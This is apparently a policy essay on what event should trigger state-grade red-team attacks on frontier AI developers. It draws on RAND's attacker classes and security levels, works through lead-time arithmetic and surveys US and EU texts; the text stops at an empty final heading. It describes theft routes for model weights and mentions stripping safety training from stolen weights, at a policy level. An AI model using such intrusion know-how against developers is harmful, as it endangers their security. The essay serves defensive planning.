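# Choosing the trigger for state-grade security testing of frontier AI developers

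## What state-grade testing is and what a trigger has to specify

In state-grade security testing, an authorised team with the skill, time and tools of a leading state's offensive cyber service attacks an AI developer's defences and reports what it finds. Security professionals call an authorised attacking team a red team, so this one is a state-grade red team. Its main target is the developer's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The proposals concern frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day. The team is meant to be comparable to a foreign intelligence service so that the test shows whether such a service could take the weights.

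Such tests are scarce and intrusive, so a rule that requires them needs a trigger, an observable event or measurement that makes a test due. Four candidate triggers come up repeatedly. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers. A national-security designation is a government decision to place a named model, developer or site under special security rules. Any of these triggers is useful only if it comes early enough for the team to test and the developer to fix the problems found before the model's weights are worth stealing.

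### What a thief gets

A model's weights are stored as a file. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes copying it out of a company's network hard but possible. The expensive work of training is over by the time the file exists. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per roughly 750 words. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model on and its architecture (the structure fixed before training begins), which an attacker may be able to infer from the weights.

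The thief also doesn't need the research team or the months of work, as Toner points out, and can modify the model or build on it. Money is probably not the motive. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia could not profit by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. A state would want to use the model itself, for example in military or intelligence work. That makes unreleased models a concern, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* identifies their theft as the real risk to US interests. Developers often use a new model inside the company before they release it, a practice known as internal deployment, so the weights can be worth stealing well before release.

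Theft is hard to reverse because the developer loses control of a model once a copy runs on someone else's machines. On its own servers, the developer can watch what users ask, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to a stolen copy. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, stresses that a thief can also remove the safety training. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, cite research in which relatively few additional training examples stripped out the safeguards and left the capabilities intact. Nor can the developer disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. The weights stay as capable as they were on the day of the theft and lose value only as newer models overtake them, so a security test after the theft can protect only the next model.

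### The public record on theft

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly confirmed to have copied the weights of a closed frontier model. However, in 2024 RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Press reports described the two leaks, one of Meta's language model in March 2023 and one of a model by the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both were leaks onto the open internet, not break-ins by a foreign service.

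Toner lists three thefts of other material. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, who had copied large volumes of confidential material, much of it about AI chips, while working at Google in 2022 and 2023. In April 2026 hackers seized four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data to the leading US developers. Harjas (2026) reports in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the security start-up Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employee accounts in July 2026. Control of an employee account does not amount to access to the weights, but it can be a first step towards it.

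Much of what the news calls model theft is distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. An April 2026 White House memorandum, quoted in CNAS (2026), accused entities based mainly in China of distilling US models on an industrial scale. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese firms, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. Distillation may harm the developer, but it goes through the same interface that paying customers use, and Toner says it cannot steal a model wholesale. A red team that tried to reach the weight servers would reveal little about distillation. The distillation cases also don't prove that weights are already being stolen, which is a separate problem with different remedies.

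The absence of a confirmed theft offers limited reassurance, because an undetected theft would look much the same from outside as no theft. National-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A rule triggered by a confirmed theft would therefore depend on an event that the public may never hear about.

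### Attackers and security levels

"A state could get in" is too vague for a rule because states run operations of very different sizes. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system could likely stop it. These definitions are now widely used. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints them unchanged and extends them from model weights to research secrets.

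| Security level | Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with fewer means but real access | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
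| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, one year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the strongest states rank highest |

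Most of the argument about frontier developers concerns the step from SL3 upwards. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both companies stood at or just below SL3 in December 2026. SL3 mainly aims to reduce the number of ways in and to guard against the company's own staff. Employees can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and there are two independent layers of security. At SL4, the developer no longer relies on software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Physical devices cap how fast data can leave the weight store, specialised hardware guards every external interface, and the number of independent layers rises to four. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except where they serve users, with eight layers of security and protection equivalent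 to that for top-secret intelligence. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach without help from the national-security community, and some of its measures may take years to build.

The claims of protection become weaker at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. The experts behind the scale also disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Their failure to settle this on paper is a fair argument for live tests, but also a reason not to treat a pass as proof of security.

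"State-grade" could mean either OC4 or OC5 in the table, and the two differ tenfold in people and a hundredfold in money. Gekker and colleagues report that companies can buy red-teaming at OC3 and, in part, at OC4, but that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. If a rule doesn't specify a class, the developer can hire the cheaper kind of team and claim to have complied.

### Four activities under one name

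Officials, companies and journalists use "testing" and "red-teaming" for quite different activities. Most existing thresholds are for testing what a model can do, but because the terms are shared, a hurried drafter may borrow one for a test that involves a live attack on the developer.

Capability testing measures what a model can do. In 2025 several companies tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Nobody had to attack the servers that held the weights to run these tests, but safeguards on the public product do not help once a thief has the weights. The US government now does capability testing as well. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026)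 reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service, has a key role in a voluntary model-testing programme. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. It calls this red-teaming too, although testing a model does not test the security of the company that built it.

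A second activity is requiring a security level. Nevo reports in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for a model that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties was to raise security to SL2. This capability threshold does lead to better protection of the weights, but it obliges the company to install defences, not to let anyone attack them. If a legislator used the same threshold to trigger state-grade testing, the testers would be attacking SL2 defences, which are meant to stop a lone professional with $10,000. They would get in, and no one would learn anything new.

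Auditors examine documents and controls. The SL4 measures that RAND lists include compliance with FedRAMP High, a US government security standard for cloud services, which an auditor can check from records, interviews and samples of the systems on the company's inventory. If a forgotten second copy of the weights is on a research server missing from that inventory, the company may well pass the audit, even though an attacker needs only that copy. Gekker and colleagues warn that audits can become box-checking, but they want auditors to test real implementation, so audits and live tests overlap somewhat. An audit disrupts little, so a capability score that justifies one may be far too low to justify an intrusion. If the audit is a formality before launch, its trigger may come far too late for an intrusion test.

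This discussion is about live attacks. Nevo, first author on the 2024 RAND study, proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use unknown software flaws, physical intrusion, social engineering (tricking employees) and insider credentials, and the developer would have to fix critical findings quickly. The exercises would cover "strategically important" AI systems every quarter, and the proposal includes no capability score.

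A drafter can still use a capability score to trigger a live attack, but has to choose a new score so that the attack happens when defences are strong enough to be worth testing and there is still time to fix them.

### Why not test all the time?

The usual argument for waiting for a trigger starts from the scarcity of qualified testers. Gekker and colleagues describe OC5 expertise as scarce, and VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models, at a time when it is also dealing with AI-driven advances in code-breaking. While these specialists are working inside one company, they are unavailable for work elsewhere.

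The testing is also intrusive. Gekker and colleagues describe a realistic test as one that can involve malware, deception of employees, real or simulated human intelligence, and attempts to enter the building, sometimes without the knowledge of the company's own security team. The testers may also receive insider credentials and full knowledge of the system, to simulate an attacker with years to prepare. Few firms would accept that from a government on an open-ended basis, and a government that can enter at will has considerable power over a private company. Finally, a successful test produces a report on how to reach the model weights. That report is itself worth stealing, and each further test creates another one.

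The opposing view is that leading developers should face attack continuously. Gekker and colleagues suggest that continuous or near-continuous assessment may prove more valuable than periodic exercises, and point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two or more inspectors full-time at every operating reactor. Continuous testing has real advantages. A company's systems change weekly, so a clean result in spring is weak evidence of security in autumn. Continuous testing also does not depend on a measurement that someone might take too late or dispute. Three of the paper's authors work at Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations, though the argument does not depend on the authors' neutrality.

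The strength of the scarcity objection depends on the attacker class. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. Testing each of five developers once a year at that level would use less than five per cent of that capacity, which is demanding but possible. At OC5 the strongest states can manage only a handful of operations in total, so continuously testing every leading developer is unrealistic, even with the shortcuts that insider credentials allow. The case for continuous testing is therefore good up to about OC4 but weak above it.

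Even a continuous testing regime needs a rule for which companies it covers and when coverage starts. The term "leading developer" doesn't specify a numerical threshold, so someone must still decide when a fast-growing company qualifies. This is the same trigger problem, except that the decision is made once per company instead of once per model.

### The five parts of a trigger

Any trigger, in a statute, a company policy or a think-tank proposal, can be taken apart with five questions:

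- What does the rule measure?
- At what value does it fire? This is the threshold.
- Who observes the measurement?
- What does the firing set in motion?
- By when?

Serious proposals often leave some of these details unspecified. Nevo's proposal for quarterly exercises is clear about what happens and how often, but it gives no measure or threshold for strategic importance and names no body to decide which systems have it. Those gaps may be fine in an essay meant to win support for an idea, but a company's lawyers would quickly find them.

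An invented clause shows how the questions work:

> If the Agency finds that a model completes at least 50 per cent of the tasks in its cyber-attack evaluation, a state-grade red team shall, within 90 days, begin attacking the systems that hold the model's weights.

The trigger appears complete on a first reading. It is based on the share of tasks the model completes, with a threshold of 50 per cent. The Agency observes the score, which is better than leaving it to a developer with an interest in keeping it low. Reaching the threshold leads to an attack on the systems that hold the weights, with a deadline of 90 days.

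The clause leaves several gaps. The Agency can score only the models it receives, and the developer has no duty to submit one at any particular stage. A company could therefore use a model internally for months before the evaluation without breaking the clause. The clause also doesn't specify which attacker class the red team must emulate, so either OC4 or OC5 would satisfy the wording. The only consequence of meeting the trigger is the attack itself. Nobody has to fix the weaknesses it exposes, and the developer may keep using and copying the model in the meantime.

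The clause's worst flaw is that its deadline applies only to the start of the attack. Suppose the attack lasts three months and the repairs take six (these figures are invented, as is the clause). The defences would then be sound a year after the Agency recorded the model's score, and for that whole year the model's weights would have been protected only by the old defences.

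## Working out how early a trigger must fire

The invented clause left a model's weights exposed for a year because nothing started until the Agency had scored an existing model. To avoid this, a drafter has to estimate when the weights will be worth stealing, subtract the time that testing and repair will take, and look for an event that happens before the resulting date. Nobody can know either number precisely, but rough estimates are enough to rule out some triggers.

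### The stages of a model's life

Work on a frontier model starts long before any weights exist, when the developer, or a cloud company acting for it, orders the chips. Later the developer plans a particular training run, and a rule could require it to register the run by telling a public body its size and start date. The model then goes through pretraining, the main training stage, where it learns from a huge body of text and other data. Next is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer then uses the model inside the company (internal deployment) and finally releases it to customers.

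Real projects are messier than this. One order of chips may serve several models, and staff may use an early version of a model while its training continues. The order of events still matters to a drafter, because only some stages leave evidence outside the company. A chip supplier has its own copy of the purchase contract, but when a developer starts to use a model internally, there may be nothing for an outsider to see.

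### Three meanings of "worth stealing"

Weights are commercially valuable once copying them would save a rival developer time or money. In practice, the model has to be better than anything the rival has built or can download for free. The accusations of distillation suggest that there is plenty of demand for copying such models. Distillation requires querying a working model, so outsiders mostly have to wait for the release. A thief can copy the weights earlier, and if the finished model will be well ahead of the rival's, a nearly finished version probably is too. Weights therefore tend to become commercially valuable before training ends.

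Weights become dangerous in the wrong hands once someone who has them could strip out the safeguards and do severe harm that they couldn't have done before. This date is harder to find because a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, before any evaluation reveals it. To allow for this gap, RAND mentions the option of protecting potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them.

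The third meaning is that possession of the weights could change the balance between states. This is the concern in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which names an AI developer close to fully automating its own research as a primary use case for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. It argues that, at that point, a model's economic value comes more from the research it does inside the company than from paying customers. A state that stole the model could speed up its own AI programme, and a state that couldn't steal it would have reason to sabotage the model. The natural date for this meaning is the start of internal deployment, or slightly earlier, and the release date matters little.

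Unlike danger, this kind of value depends on which state gets the weights. The same weights could transform one state's position but do nothing for another that already has an equal model.

Commercial value is too low a bar for a state-grade test, since almost every frontier model has it and there are few qualified testers. The other two meanings, danger and strategic importance, fit the purpose better, though either could produce a date that is months wrong. For planning, it seems sensible to assume that a model that will be dangerous or strategically important becomes worth stealing shortly before it is finished, because a thief would lose little by taking a version from the last weeks of training.

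### What a thief can take before the model is finished

During a long training run, the developer regularly saves the weights as a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out, and existing security standards don't sufficiently cover access to the systems that store it.

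A checkpoint from early in the training run is a poor model that few spies would want. One from the end of pretraining is much more tempting because the thief can attempt the remaining stages alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques applied after pretraining are typically cheap and can bring major jumps in capability. They mean methods such as light fine-tuning. A long course of reinforcement learning costs much more, so the thief's version may be less capable than the original, though it could still be dangerous.

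Research secrets can be worth stealing even earlier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, the new methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold efficiency gain each year.

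Stolen weights give the thief a capability to use at once, while a stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds. Applying the method requires enough chips, data and engineers, but a thief without them could sell it to a state that has them. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to build the model.

Researchers may have tried a new technique on small models before anyone ordered chips for the large one. In that case, no trigger tied to the large model can fire early enough to protect the technique. Location is also a problem, because weights are a big file on a server, but an insight may be in a document, a slide or an engineer's head, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted included specialists in recruiting and manipulating people, and in the workshop discussions that kind of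 spying consistently ranked as the top threat.

A rule meant to protect research secrets needs regular tests of the company, with a strong focus on its staff, regardless of which model is in training. A countdown to a particular date makes sense only when the rule is meant to protect model weights.

### The lead-time test

Lead time runs from the firing of the trigger to the moment the weights become worth stealing. Four jobs have to fit into it:

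> lead time ≥ authorisation + testing + repair + retesting

Authorisation includes legal permission, the testers' security clearances and an agreement on what they may attack. During testing, they carry out the attack. The developer then repairs the faults they find, and the testers return to check that the repairs work and haven't opened another way in.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose authorisation takes 2 months, testing 3, repair 6 and retesting 1, or 12 months in total. The developer finishes the weights at month 0, but they are worth stealing from month −1, when a near-final checkpoint exists. The drafter is considering four triggers: the chip order at month −18, registration of the training run at month −6, an evaluation of the finished model at month 0, and a national-security designation at month +1.

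With the chip order as the trigger, the lead time is 17 months. The red team has permission by month −16 and finishes the attack by month −13. The developer completes the repairs by month −7, and the red team confirms them by month −6. That leaves five months to spare.

Registration gives only five months of lead time. The attack ends at month −1, just as the weights become worth stealing, so the red team delivers its list of ways in when it would be most useful to a real thief. The developer needs until month +5 to close them, and the retest ends at month +6, so the weights are exposed for seven months. If the trigger is an evaluation of the finished model, the exposure lasts 13 months. If it is a designation one month later, the exposure lasts 14.

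Repair time is the least certain of the four durations, so the table varies it and holds the other three constant.

| Trigger | Lead time | Repair takes 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip order (month −18) | 17 months | 8 to spare | 5 to spare | 1 exposed | 13 exposed |
| Registration (month −6) | 5 months | 4 exposed | 7 exposed | 13 exposed | 25 exposed |
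| Evaluation of finished model (month 0) | −1 month | 10 exposed | 13 exposed | 19 exposed | 31 exposed |
| Designation (month +1) | −2 months | 11 exposed | 14 exposed | 20 exposed | 32 exposed |

Only the chip order passes, and only if repairs take no more than 11 months. Registration fails however quick the repairs are, because authorisation, testing and retesting alone would take six months and the lead time is five. Registration can work only if the drafter shortens those steps. Giving the team standing permission, for instance, would leave the developer one month for repairs, which might be enough to delete stray copies of the weights but not to rebuild the systems that hold them. The last two triggers fire after the weights are worth stealing, so faster work can shorten the exposure but can't prevent it.

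The margins also depend on the date chosen for "worth stealing". Suppose the drafter cares only about the balance between states and thinks the model will become worth stealing at month +3, after the developer's staff have learned to use it for serious research. Every trigger then gains four months. Registration is three months late instead of seven, and the evaluation is nine months late instead of 13. The ranking stays the same, and the chip order is still the only trigger that fires early enough.

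The test is somewhat too strict because it assumes the four jobs happen one after another. A developer could start fixing the worst faults while the attack is still going on. Exposure also shrinks gradually as the repairs go in, and those repairs may protect the next model too, so a late test can still be worth having.

The test is also too lenient because a trigger can pass it even if the red team attacks the wrong systems. Eighteen months before the weights exist, the data centre that will hold them may be a building site. The team could spend three months attacking the developer's older systems, confirm the repairs at month −6, and learn little about a computing cluster that goes into service at month −4. An early trigger is useful for starting the work, but at least the retest has to be done on the systems that will hold the weights.

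### How long repairs really take

No AI developer appears to have published how long it took to repair its defences after a state-grade test. The only figures are expert estimates, which range from about one to five years.

RAND gave the shorter estimate. In 2024 it listed urgent measures for frontier developers and judged most of them feasible within about a year if the developer made them a priority. A developer would gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, harden the software through which staff use the weights, and set up a programme to detect disloyal insiders. It would also add overlapping layers of defence and hire an advanced outside red team. RAND rated confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running, as harder than the other measures.

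Even a year of repairs is one month too long for the chip-order trigger in the example. The repairs also do not make a company safe against states. RAND's benchmarks place most of these measures at SL2 and SL3, and confidential computing at SL4.

Measures described as "feasible within a year" may also take longer in practice. About two and a half years after RAND published its list, the security reviews that Faisal reported still rated OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than SL3. The companies have grown a lot since 2024, so a low rating doesn't prove that they ignored the advice, but it does suggest that a drafter should treat one year as optimistic.

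RAND gave five years as an example of how long it might take to develop and deploy defences against the most capable states. Five years from 2024 is 2029, close to the date in the *SL5 Standard*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart and colleagues for the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit group works with security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues argue that developers must start on these measures now if SL5 is to be possible by 2028 or 2029, because nobody can add them quickly once the need becomes urgent.

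Building requirements are one reason a trigger must fire early. The draft requires any room with network access to protected models to follow the construction rules that US intelligence agencies use for their most secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and shielding must keep stray radio signals from leaking out. Builders must install as much of the shielding as practicable during construction.

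The network design is just as hard to change late. Each isolated weight store has to sit inside a single facility, and any transfer to another store that exceeds the cap on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to spread one training run over several sites. A developer that learned of the problem from a red team's report halfway through such a run might have to redesign the run.

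Chips take the longest to influence. The draft calls for AI chips that can protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them, and the manufacturer has to design those features in before production begins. Current commercial chips don't fully meet this requirement. The chip's design is normally fixed by the time a developer places an order, so even the trigger at month −18 comes too late to add the missing features. The developer would have to wait for a later generation of chips and rely on other defences in the meantime.

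The Task Force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. That matches the repair time in the worked example, but only for a developer that has already put up the buildings, influenced the chip design and vetted its staff. Any other developer would need several years. On the default path, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably not be in place before AI systems reach the thresholds for automated AI research. Those are the systems whose theft could most affect the balance between states.

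These dates are judgements by people campaigning for SL5, who ask in the draft for evidence that would change them. The draft also lists problems that have no reliable solution yet. It leaves open whether a private company can vet staff well enough to keep out a foreign service's agents, and whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links between sites against the strongest states. If the red team gets in by one of those routes, there is no repair time to put into the calculation.

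Nevo considers what government would have to do and also concludes that adequate protection is years away. Nevo proposes a national sprint of two to three years, coordinated by the White House and covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and security operations. The NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA would help developers search their code for weaknesses. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop ways to rewrite vulnerable software and prove mathematically that critical parts behave as intended. Other agencies would share technology that protects chips against tampering, map the supply chain and design screening for staff with sensitive access.

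Officials would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then fund small prototypes that can run models but not pretrain them, and finally build full-scale sites with industry at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo doesn't give a separate date for each step. Two to three years is best read as the length of the coordinated government effort, and the full-scale sites could easily take longer.

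A red-team report would probably call for both quick and slow repairs. The team might find a forgotten copy of the weights, which the developer can delete that afternoon, and a weakness in the building, which it can't fix without moving out. RAND warns that different kinds of attack can be independent routes to the weights, so strong defences on one don't make up for a gap in another. The lead-time test should therefore use the time needed to close the last route open to the rule's chosen class of attacker, rather than an average of the repair times.

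The rule also has to define what counts as closed, because the relevant standards are still being developed. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, included talks on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). NIST also has draft guidance on AI data centres, but the law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that it is voluntary for private companies. Unless the rule sets its own pass mark for the retest, the developer and the red team could argue for months about whether the repair is finished.

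Where repairs would take years, moving the weights may be quicker. Nevo suggests that the small prototype sites could double as emergency facilities for models that turn out, after training, to need the highest protection. This would help with triggers that fire on a finished model, if a site already exists with enough chips to run the model. The developer would also have to find and delete every copy it doesn't transfer, since the move would not protect those.

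## Using training compute or spending as the trigger

Most laws and bills on frontier AI already use training compute to decide which models they cover, so a drafter who needs an early trigger will probably start with compute. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check the estimate against chips and contracts. Several laws and bills also use the developer's spending or revenue. However, legislators did not write these thresholds to trigger red-team testing, and whether they would trigger it in time depends on details such as which stages of training count.

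### How to estimate compute

The usual estimate needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the weights. Tokens are short pieces of text, on average a little less than a word each. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula should count only the active parameters.

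Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can multiply four other numbers:

> training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed of one chip × share of peak speed achieved

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method and allow an error of 30 per cent. Under these guidelines, developers count all the compute that adds to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments and safety evaluations don't count.

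### Who can see it before a run

The developer is the first to know how much compute a training run will use, because its engineers choose the model's size and data when they plan the run. A cloud provider can calculate the most compute a customer could use from the number of chips rented, their speed and the length of the rental. It can't easily tell whether the customer is training one large model, training several small ones or serving users. A chip seller may learn of the project before the data centre is ready, but knows only how much computing power the buyer will own.

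The provider could calculate the maximum compute available under a rental contract. For example, 20,000 chips rented for 150 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, could perform at most 2.6×10²⁶ operations. Chips in a large run might achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed, which would reduce the total to about 10²⁶. The provider could report a contract of that size before anyone switched the chips on.

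Two US texts rely on things outsiders can see, such as computing clusters and hardware sales. President Biden's executive order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone who acquired a single-site cluster with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and computing power. It also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. In 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed that companies selling or renting out large amounts of hardware should have to report large deals and vet their customers. The policy archive AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces their proposal.

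The 20,000-chip cluster can perform 2×10¹⁹ operations per second, a fifth of the order's limit, so its owner would not have had to report it. Yet a five-month training run on it can pass 10²⁶ operations. A hardware trigger needs a lower limit or one that also accounts for running time.

### A model that crosses the threshold late

Suppose a developer uses those 20,000 chips to train a model with 2×10¹¹ parameters on 2×10¹³ tokens. Pretraining takes 6 × (2×10¹¹) × (2×10¹³) = 2.4×10²⁵ operations. The developer then adds 8×10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.04×10²⁶. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of peak speed throughout, the run looks like this:

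| Day | Event | Compute used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pretraining starts | 0 |
| 14 | The model passes 10²⁵ | 1×10²⁵ |
| 35 | Pretraining ends and reinforcement learning starts | 2.4×10²⁵ |
| 145 | The model passes 10²⁶ | 1×10²⁶ |
| 150 | Training ends | 1.04×10²⁶ |

This model never reaches 10²⁶ under a rule that counts only pretraining. If the rule also counts later training, the model passes 10²⁶ less than a week before it is finished. By then, a thief would have wanted the weights for weeks, so a trigger based on compute already used would fail the lead-time test.

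A trigger based on planned compute works better because it can take effect before day 0. It still gives only about five months of lead time, roughly the same as registration in the earlier worked example, where the work took 12 months. A longer lead requires a trigger based on the chip order or the rental contract.

Plans also change. The developer might honestly plan 4×10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, then double the amount in the third month because the model is still improving. Estimation error is another problem. If a US rule with a 10²⁶ threshold copied the European 30 per cent margin, the developer could report an expected total of 8×10²⁵ for this model and still be just within the permitted error. A drafter could deal with both problems by setting the trigger for planned compute well below the level that matters.

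### What the existing texts require

A new president rescinded Order 14110 by executive order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The senators' framework remained a proposal. The EU's AI Act is law, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with it, with security rules in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares SB 53 with other state laws and the EU's rules.

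The two newest texts are from 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026), was referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). In June, Anthropic (2026), itself a frontier developer, published an *Advanced AI Framework* with recommendations for governments.

| Text | Threshold | Who is covered | Main duties | Attack on the developer required? |
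|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Companies developing such models or intending to; owners of very large clusters | Report training plans, protection of weights and results of model tests | No |
| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework (2024 proposal) | 10²⁶ | Developers of general-purpose models or models for certain high-risk fields; large hardware sellers and renters | Give notice before training, meet cybersecurity standards, get a licence before release | No |
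| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Notify the Commission, manage risks, protect the model and its infrastructure | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Same as the Act | Providers that sign | Name the attackers to defend against, adopt security measures, get outside reviews where appropriate | Yes, red-teaming "as appropriate", but not by a state-grade team |
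| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers | Publish a safety framework that covers weight security, report serious incidents | No |
| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | 10²⁶, with more duties at two tiers of revenue and spending | Developers that have trained such a model or started to | Publish a safety framework, undergo annual audits and, at the top tier, independent assessment | No |
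| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026 proposal) | 10²⁵, plus a revenue or spending test | Developers that meet both conditions | Test for catastrophic risks, publish reports, hire an evaluator, run a security programme | Yes, regular penetration testing, but not by a state-grade team |

The order's "red-team testing" was capability testing of models, so it belongs in the "No" rows. The two texts that do call for attacks leave the developer a lot of choice. A company that signs the Code decides which attackers its security must stop. It has to consider criminals, insiders and "other expected threat actors", but the Code doesn't require these to include a leading state. The company can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

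Anthropic proposes mandatory security tests in which testers attack the systems that hold weights, research secrets and training infrastructure. The tests would also cover insider threats. The developer would tell a government agency what kinds of weakness the testers found and how much progress it had made in fixing them. Anthropic doesn't specify a class of attacker, and it would try tests run by or with the government later, "as the field matures". The same requirements would apply to Anthropic.

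Regulators could perhaps require such a test under the FRONTIER Act without a further law. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the independent assessments, and these might include a test attack. The assessors would have access to the developer's systems and could hire specialists. But the bill doesn't mention an attack, and a developer could argue in court that an assessment of its policies and safeguards does not include breaking into its building.

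Timing is the bigger problem. A developer comes under the bill once it starts training a model of the required size. If it then qualifies for the first spending tier, it has at least 90 days to publish its safety framework and arrange an audit. In the worked run, that deadline would fall on day 90 at the earliest, when the model would be two months from completion. The EU's rule is quicker because developers should estimate compute before the main pretraining run starts, and they have two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

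The version of the bill that one of its sponsors posted prints the threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the intended figure, 10²⁶.

### Spending as the trigger

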